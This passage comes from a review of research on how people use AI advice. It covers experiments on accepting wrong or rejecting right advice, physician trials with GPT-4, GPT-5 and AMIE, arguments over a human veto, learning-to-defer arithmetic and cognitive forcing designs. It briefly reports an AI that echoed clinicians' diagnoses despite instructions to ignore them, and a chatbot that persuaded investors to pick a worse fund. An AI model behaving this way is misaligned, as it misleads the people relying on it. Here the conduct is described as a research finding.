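| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
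| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants in the second group became better at telling right advice from wrong, rejecting more of the wrong advice and following more of the right advice. But they still followed most of the wrong advice after consulting the chatbot. The chatbot, which was wrong half the time, also no longer improved their performance. They averaged 63.3% with access to it, no better than without it.

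Because the same participants received both money and feedback, the experiment doesn't show which one helped. This matters outside the laboratory, where an employer can easily pay for accuracy but often can't tell users the right answer after each decision.

Participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. In the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's wrong advice more often. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed it less often in the first experiment, but not in the second.

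### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The questions were hard for people, and Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, got almost all of them wrong.

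In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it for advice declined only 3%. Across the experiments, accuracy in the groups with no money at stake was 27% without the model and 9% with it. The model led people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and to give up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

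In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the model rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, and people with access to it rated theirs at 76. In a later experiment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions without advice but only 1% when it appeared automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues then added financial stakes for some groups, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the results of the experiment that reminded participants of these stakes before every question.

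| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They also declined to answer a little more often and were right more often. Still, they lost an average of 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. People without the AI lost an average of half a cent.

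The improvement is consistent with earlier research on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people follow fewer wrong recommendations when they are accountable for accuracy. The stakes here were small, and a larger penalty might have had a larger effect.

### What planted errors cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it is reasonable to follow advice depends on what the user knows, as the previous section explained, and the participants had little way of knowing that this advice was usually wrong. Many had probably used chatbots that usually answered their questions correctly, and it was reasonable to rely on that experience. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet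 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

With a good adviser, people should say "I don't know" less often. If the model had been right 80% of the time, following it under the same stakes would have earned an average of 6 cents per question, while declining would have earned nothing. A user who still declined 44% of the questions would have been making a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how often people decline when the advice is usually right.

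Experiments that plant errors in advice give good evidence of how wrong advice affects people and whether money or feedback helps them reject it. They can't show how many errors users would accept from an adviser that is usually right.

Users adjust to how often the adviser is wrong. People who learn that half of the answers are wrong have good reason to become suspicious, and Shaw and Nave's participants became suspicious when they received feedback. Users of an adviser that is right 97% of the time would have much less reason to be suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share of its errors. Six or seven questions are also too few for people to become bored or complacent.

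The second is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Shaw and Nave's were especially hard to spot because they matched participants' intuitions. A real adviser's errors might be obvious to any user or impossible for any user to recognise.

A better test would give groups of users advisers that were right 80%, 95% or 99% of the time, and include the same few wrong answers in every group. The share of users who caught those answers would show how attention changes as the adviser improves. At 99% accuracy, each participant would need to judge 200 cases to see two errors, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

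### Users who reject good advice

Many users rely on the adviser too little. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. On problems where it was set to give the right answer, these participants did about as well as people without access to it. With no time limit, participants who used it more than once solved 80% of those problems. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because people chose how often to use the chatbot, but about a third of participants got little or no benefit from advice they could get with a click.

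The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but consider AI advice equally valid when they only evaluate it. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. Surveys that ask people to rate an AI's advice may therefore overstate how many would follow it.

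People's stated preferences can also mislead in the other direction. Investment experiments from City St George's, University of London, reported in November 2026, found that distrust of AI didn't reduce its influence on people's decisions. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two earlier experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, in which people said which kind of adviser they preferred and then received AI or human advice over 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game with real incentives. Musso explains the purpose in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*: people often make poor financial judgements, and algorithm aversion could stop them from benefiting from good advice, but only if it affects how they use the advice as well as which adviser they prefer.

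The two findings can both be true. In the investment game, everyone received advice, so a participant who would have preferred a human couldn't avoid hearing from the AI. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust an adviser may never ask it anything, even if they would have followed its advice once they saw it.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot can influence investors more than a person can. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better, so differences in taste couldn't justify choosing the other. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants heard that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.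 Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective.

A chatbot that deliberately promotes a bad fund is different from an adviser that makes occasional mistakes, but the figures give a rough idea of how the benefits and harms compare. If people responded to honest advice in the same way, a chatbot that recommended the right fund 90% of the time would raise the share of good choices by about 15 percentage points. A chatbot would do more harm than good only if it was right less than about 60% of the time.

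## Deciding who has the final say

In most of the experiments described so far, the adviser made a recommendation and the user decided. An organisation could instead let the adviser decide every case, or let it decide some and leave the rest to the user. When the adviser is more accurate than its users, leaving every decision to the users often reduces accuracy. The size of the loss, and whether anything makes up for it, depends on the task.

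### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

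Hedges' g puts results from different tasks on a common scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. On this scale, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the experiments showed augmentation, where people with AI beat people alone, but not synergy, where they beat both people alone and AI alone.

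The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but lost to the AI alone by 0.54. So people usually do better with a more accurate adviser, though usually not as well as the adviser would do alone.

In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI did better by itself. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either.

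Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that participants' errors were independent of the AI's. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of them, the participant or the AI, would have been right about 48% of the time. Always siding with the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of those cases, but to reach their final score, participants must have chosen correctly in only about 60%. With the birds, when only one was right, participants would have been correct 61% of the time by always trusting themselves, and they chose correctly about 86% of the time.

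Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the average result, but the type of task did. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When people wrote or made something, combinations scored 0.19 higher, though the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. An adviser's user is nearly always choosing between options, so the first figure is the relevant one here.

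Results vary widely around these averages, and chance explains very little of the variation. Most of the AI systems are also old, and many participants were students or online workers. Nevertheless, later trials with professionals have also found that users with a more accurate AI adviser do worse than the adviser alone.

### Would users do better if they could learn?

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers and argue that the poor results partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. Only ten papers included outcome feedback for any participants, and people who never learn the right answers can't find out where the AI is weak.

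When participants received feedback, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 on average, but it did worse by 0.17 when they received none. The intervals for both averages and for the difference between them (−0.01 to 0.69) include zero.

The pattern was clearer in experiments that explained the AI's answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both, it did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps only if users can find out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers.

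This is a reasonable idea with weak support. None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. Several factors acting together, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain the result. The most favourable estimate, for feedback with explanations, rests on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

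In three studies with data on every trial, when useful signals were available, participants gradually learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were. This is an improvement, but people who always agreed with the AI would only match its accuracy.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the trial mentioned at the start in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. After adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from −4 to 8 points.

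GPT-4's 92% when working alone was a score for reasoning, not the share of diagnoses that were right. Physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure why physicians gained so little. They may have prompted GPT-4 poorly or dismissed its correct suggestions.

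The next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested decisions about treatment and further tests, with 92 physicians and five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also didn't penalise wrong suggestions, which favours anyone who lists many options.

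Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on the disappointing diagnosis result by changing how physicians and AI worked together. Their 70 clinicians used a customised GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, listed the disagreements, and criticised each possibility. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards.

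Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the group that saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%.

Letting the clinician answer first failed to give two independent opinions here, because the AI could see the clinician's answer and leaned towards it even when instructed to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A developer can prevent this by generating the AI's opinion before the software shows it the clinician's.

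Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, which used the same cases and scoring. They may be right, but 39% of their clinicians used generative AI at least weekly, against 16% in the earlier trial, and no group used ordinary GPT-4 for comparison.

### Trials with stronger models

A stronger model doesn't by itself close the gap between the accuracy of AI-assisted users and that of the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three. Clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time, and those with GPT-5's suggestions were right 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

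In this trial, most of the clinicians' lost accuracy clearly came from under-reliance on GPT-5. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 was also right, so this result doesn't show how well clinicians resist bad advice.

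Before seeing the suggestions, the clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the 20-point difference in final accuracy between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

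*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists several more comparisons, including one by McDuff and colleagues in which 20 physicians worked on difficult published cases with a version of Google's PaLM 2. The table includes it with the other trials. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI the physicians closed when they had its help. The trials used different scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

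| Task and model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment and testing, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Published cases, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4 second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

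In every trial, physicians with AI scored between physicians alone and the AI alone. None of the trials shows that physicians improved the AI's answers. In the treatment trial and Everett and colleagues' trial, the difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone could have been due to chance, so those two trials don't show that physicians made the answers worse either.

Some newer trials don't test the AI alone, so they can show augmentation (the person does better with the AI than without it) but not synergy (the two together do better than either alone). In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Each patient had one assessment made with AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini, and one without. Specialists who didn't know which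 was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

### From better answers to healthier patients

All these trials used written records of past or invented patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients visiting clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, to use the clinics' record system with or without an AI that warned them of possible mistakes.

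Officers with the AI recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients seen by officers without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

An earlier study of the same tool had looked more promising. OpenAI, which worked on it with the clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. The two results are compatible because about 98% of patients in the trial avoided treatment failure with or without the AI, so preventing some mistakes could change few outcomes in two weeks. The trial shows that any benefit on this measure is probably modest, but it doesn't rule one out.

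### The argument for letting the adviser decide

If users make a more accurate adviser's answers worse, the obvious remedy is to let the AI decide without them. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to outperform both unaided physicians and physicians using AI at tasks such as taking histories, diagnosing and choosing treatments. They expect it to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

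They argue mainly that AI already beats physicians at these tasks in many tests, that physicians, like other experts, are especially prone to override good algorithmic advice, and that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to supervise it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) also reports their comparison with chess, where teams of people and computers were once the strongest players but computers alone had overtaken them by 2017.

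The evidence that AI performs well on its own is strong. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of tests on primary care cases, while physicians scored 66.9. For initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6 and physicians scored 61.2.

Good scores on written cases don't establish that patients would do better, though. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that hospitals have often improved a measurable step in care, such as following a guideline, without improving patients' health. The Kenyan trial, which Ranji cites as an example, is weaker support than Ranji suggests, because its interval is consistent with a real benefit and it had no group treated by AI alone. But the general objection is sound. To settle the matter, a trial would have to compare the health of real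 patients treated by AI alone, by physicians alone and by physicians with AI, and no trial described here does so.

Written cases also give the AI information that somebody has already gathered and selected. In a clinic, a patient might forget to mention a drug or describe a pain badly. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic. Many of those models are now outdated, so the figure probably understates what current models can do.

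Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they say AI hasn't reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Even if AI is better on average, there may still be cases that people should decide. Vaccaro and colleagues' result applies to systems in which people could override the AI on any case. People whose overrides make decisions worse overall may still improve them on some kinds of case, and an organisation can find out which.

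### A test for the human veto

In a yes-or-no decision, when the user overrides the adviser, one of them is right and the other wrong. The effect of letting users override is therefore:

change in correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides

Suppose doctors override an adviser in 60 of 1,000 decisions, and later results show that the doctors were right in 25. They corrected 25 errors and introduced 35, so there were 10 fewer correct decisions than without the veto. If the adviser was right 950 times, the doctors caught half of its 50 errors, but final accuracy still fell from 95% to 94%.

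The veto raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the 85%-accurate AI on 26 of every 100 applications, and only about 8 of those overrides were right.

Sixty overrides are too few for a firm conclusion. With 25 of them right, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 54%, so the veto might help slightly. It takes about 280 overrides to reliably distinguish a rate of 42% from one of 50%. Users have little reason to override an accurate adviser, so a single clinic might need years to collect that many.

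When a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the adviser would have accepted, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't check whether the override was right. It could follow the adviser in a random sample of these disagreements and see who repays. Where that would be unethical, independent specialists could judge the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the adviser.

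Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that in all 60 cases the adviser would have sent the patient home and the doctor ordered another test. If missing the disease does as much harm as ten unnecessary tests, the 25 right overrides prevented as much harm as 250 unnecessary tests would cause, while the 35 wrong ones led to only 35 such tests. The veto is then well worth keeping. But this would also show that the adviser's threshold was wrong. Given those harms, it should recommend a test whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, and correcting the threshold would also help patients whose doctors didn't intervene.

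Finally, an overall total can hide a group of cases in which the veto works. Suppose the doctors were right in 14 of the 20 overrides they made when the adviser stated low confidence, but in only 11 of the 40 they made when it stated high confidence.

| Adviser's confidence | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| High | 40 | 11 | 29 | −18 |
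| All | 60 | 25 | 35 | −10 |

On accuracy alone, the hospital should keep the doctors' veto for low-confidence cases and drop it for the others. It would then make 8 more correct decisions than the adviser alone and 18 more than it does now. It should first confirm the pattern on new cases, because if 60 overrides are divided in enough ways, the doctors will look good in some group by chance.

The Kenyan trial has the best data on real overrides. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated the advice in 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers didn't follow the advice in 232 cases. Even if those 232 included all 82 warnings that the panel rated lower, the officers rejected good advice at least 150 times.

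This test is slightly different because there may be several acceptable ways to treat a patient, so an officer who ignored good advice wasn't necessarily wrong. But when officers decided whether to follow, partly follow or ignore the warnings, the panel considered only 28% of their decisions justified. Changing how the software presents its warnings, which the next section covers, would be a less drastic response than removing the veto.

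### Dividing the cases

A hospital that keeps the doctors' veto only for low-confidence cases can go further and let the adviser decide the cases it is good at without a doctor seeing them. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports the economist Alex Moehring's suggestion that organisations automate decisions when the AI is highly confident and save people's attention for the hard ones.

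Low confidence alone is an imperfect guide, because a case that is hard for the adviser may be even harder for the user. Learning to defer is a method that takes both into account. The system estimates how likely the adviser and the user each are to be right about a case, and hands the case over if:

P(user right) − P(adviser right) > c

Here c is the gain in accuracy needed to justify using the user's time. If a doctor had unlimited time, c would be zero, and the doctor would handle every case they were more likely than the AI to get right.

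Suppose an adviser and a doctor could each read 1,000 scans of three kinds.

| Kind of scan | Number | Adviser right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 700 | 97% | 90% |
| Unusual anatomy | 200 | 70% | 80% |
| Blurred | 100 | 60% | 50% |

The adviser alone would be right on 87.9% of the scans and the doctor alone on 84.0%. Giving the doctor every scan on which the adviser was less than 75% confident would raise accuracy to 88.9%. A system that had learned to defer would hand over only the scans with unusual anatomy and keep the blurred ones, which would raise accuracy to 89.9%. The doctor would read 200 scans instead of 1,000.

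To learn when to hand a case to the doctor, the system needs past cases that record both the outcome and the doctor's unaided decision. The simplest approach is to build the adviser first and then train a second model to predict when the doctor will be right. The developer can also train the adviser and the handover rule together. The adviser then doesn't need to do well on scans it will hand over, so its training can focus on the ones that doctors misread. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues that used joint training to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

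The method has practical difficulties. Doctors differ, so a rule that suits the average doctor may hand cases to someone who is less accurate on them than the adviser, and the system has no record of how accurate a new doctor is. The adviser also has to recognise unusual cases. If it is confidently wrong about a disease it has never seen, it will keep the case, and nobody will check. Doctors who see only difficult scans may become worse at reading ordinary ones. The division of cases also goes out of date whenever the adviser improves. If a new version were right on 85% of the scans with unusual anatomy, there would no longer be a reason to hand over any of the three kinds of scan.

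There is little experimental evidence that dividing the work helps. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of people or AI working alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. For now, the case for dividing the work rests mainly on arithmetic like the example above, which is sound as long as the system accurately estimates who will be right.

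An organisation can also use a formula to combine the user's judgement with the adviser's into a final decision. According to Berger and colleagues, researchers have often found synergy when they combined independent judgements this way. Whether the judgements are independent affects the result. If a radiologist and an AI each estimate an 80% chance of disease from separate evidence, the combined probability is 94%, assuming a 50% chance beforehand. If both are relying on the same shadow on the same scan, it is still about 80%.

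People also make this mistake when they don't use a formula. Moehring and collaborators gave hundreds of radiologists access to an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them, but on average they did no better with it than without it. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as new evidence even though the predictions were based on much of the same information they had. Moehring notes that a slightly weaker AI could therefore help more if it used information the radiologist didn't have.

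### Reasons for human authority besides accuracy

Users sometimes have information that the adviser lacks. In the cardiology trial, AMIE received two conflicting measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping and concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right. The patient had received a treatment between the two tests, and AMIE had no access to the dates.

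This kind of private information is a good reason to involve the user, but not always a good reason to give the user a veto. The cardiologist could have told AMIE about the treatment and asked again, which would have kept the adviser's accuracy and used what the doctor knew. This approach fails when the user doesn't realise that the adviser lacks the information, or when the information is hard to put into words, such as the impression that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest.

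Many decisions also depend on values, and an adviser can't simply be more accurate about those. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a 2 cm lump that doctors find by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back for follow-up. A scan may be better for someone who dreads an invasive procedure, and monitoring for someone who doesn't have long to live. Even if an adviser could estimate the chance of cancer better than any doctor, the right choice would still depend on what the patient wants.

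In such cases it makes sense to divide the decision. The adviser estimates the probabilities, and a person weighs the possible results. The patient has the best claim to do the weighing, so this is an argument for the patient's authority more than the medical profession's. It also doesn't justify overriding the adviser's estimate. A doctor who thinks a patient would refuse surgery should record that as the reason, rather than lower the probability of cancer to change the recommendation.

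Accountability is another reason to give a person the final say. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the doctor or loan officer responsible to explain it, and a court or professional body can punish negligence. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says "physicians have to be in the loop".

A signature from someone who can't realistically catch the adviser's mistakes provides little accountability. It may also be unfair, because it blames a person who had almost no control over the result. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School says that paying people to inspect an AI's work carefully becomes more expensive as the AI improves, because each inspection is less likely to find anything. If an organisation wants to hold someone responsible, it may do better to choose someone with real control, such as the manager who decides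 which cases the adviser handles and when to stop using it.

A person who can intervene also offers some protection against failures that affect many cases at once. An adviser used in a hundred clinics will make the same mistake in all of them, whereas the mistakes of a hundred doctors would vary. If a software update caused the adviser to miss a common disease, doctors who looked at the cases might notice within days. For this reason, a human veto could be worth keeping even if it slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary times. The organisation could get much of the same protection with less work by having people review a random sample of decisions.

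For now, the law often settles who has the final say. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that medical regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. A clinic that let an AI adviser treat patients alone might therefore be unable to charge for the treatment, and liability for mistakes would be unclear. Legislators can change these rules, which determine what a clinic may do today but not what would be best for patients. While the rules remain in force, most AI advisers in medicine will have a user who can overrule them, and developers can do the most good by helping that user do so in the right cases.

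## Getting users to check the advice that needs checking

Users with limited time should check the answers most likely to be wrong and accept the rest. A designer can encourage this by making users think before they see the advice, by making checks quicker, or by holding the advice back. Any of these measures can also lead users to reject good advice. A more accurate adviser gives more good advice that users might reject, so a measure that works with a mediocre adviser may do harm with an excellent one.

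### Forcing users to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes someone think it through. Clinicians already used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried them on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. There were three forcing designs. People answered before they saw the advice in the first, waited 30 seconds for it in the second, and saw it only if they clicked a button in the third. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

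The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | All questions | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| Advice with explanation | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Advice with forcing | 57% | 67% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy when the advice was wrong, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. People would have done much better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

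Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right, so it would break even with an adviser that is right 19/(19 + 5) = 79% of the time. If the effects stayed the same with an adviser that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss is imprecise and could be close to zero, but even a small loss matters when nearly all the advice is right.

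Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort (those with a high "need for cognition"). When the advice was wrong, these people got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%. But on the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 points), so the difference between them may be small.

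Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore drop the forcing step even where it worked.

Later tests have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some of the 214 participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Asking what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Users found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a key step changed, but this reduced over-reliance less. Asking both kinds of question may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone.

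*Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forced reflection has increased automation bias in some studies, and that physicians who are interrupted too often develop "alert fatigue". Forced reflection therefore needs testing on the intended users, and is a poor default for every decision.

### Asking for the user's answer first

People who see advice first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking users for their own answer first should give them an independent view to compare with the advice.

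*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third.

In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong. Of those who judged before seeing it, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. After seeing the assessment, both groups could confirm or change their answers, and 43% of the first group's final answers were right, compared with 34% of the second's. The 9-point difference could plausibly be anything from −7 to 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first improved the final decision.

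Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's verdict, while 67 settled on "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of a judgement that the testimony supported.

The first answers were clearly better than the final ones here, so an organisation that collects first answers should keep them. If a user abandons a confident first answer, the software could send the case to a colleague. Referral would be less useful when the adviser is far more accurate than the user, because most changes of mind would then be improvements. Answering before seeing the advice also takes time on every case, and it gave no clear benefit in Everett and colleagues' trial with clinicians.

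Answering first may be more useful for noticing what the advice leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 300 Americans plan events such as a camping trip. About half, chosen at random, received a plan from GPT-4 for two of their events. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each plan.

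People with the advice wrote more complete plans, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people without it. But they included only 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for people without advice. In an earlier experiment with 200 people who could choose whether to ask for advice, 15% of the plans written with advice included a removed step, compared with 30% of those written without it. Some of that larger gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to ask and those who didn't.

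A user who lists the main steps before opening the AI's plan would at least have something to compare it with. Colombatto and colleagues didn't test this, and their results also suggest that incomplete advice can still be worth having.

They also give good evidence that receiving advice raises people's confidence in the AI. They conclude that it raises people's confidence in themselves too, but average self-confidence was the same with and without advice. People who began unsure of themselves ended somewhat more confident than similar people who got no advice, while those who began confident ended somewhat less confident than their counterparts.

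The most impressive results with an answer-first design come from expert quiz players. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 24 matches in which teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their two AIs were right 59% of the time on average. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, slightly above the 78% of the time that at least one of the two AIs was right.

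Every team answered first, so this isn't evidence that doing so caused the improvement. The question writers had also looked for questions that people and AI find hard for different reasons, which makes it easier for each to help the other. Committing to an answer also had a drawback. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

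### Making answers cheaper to check

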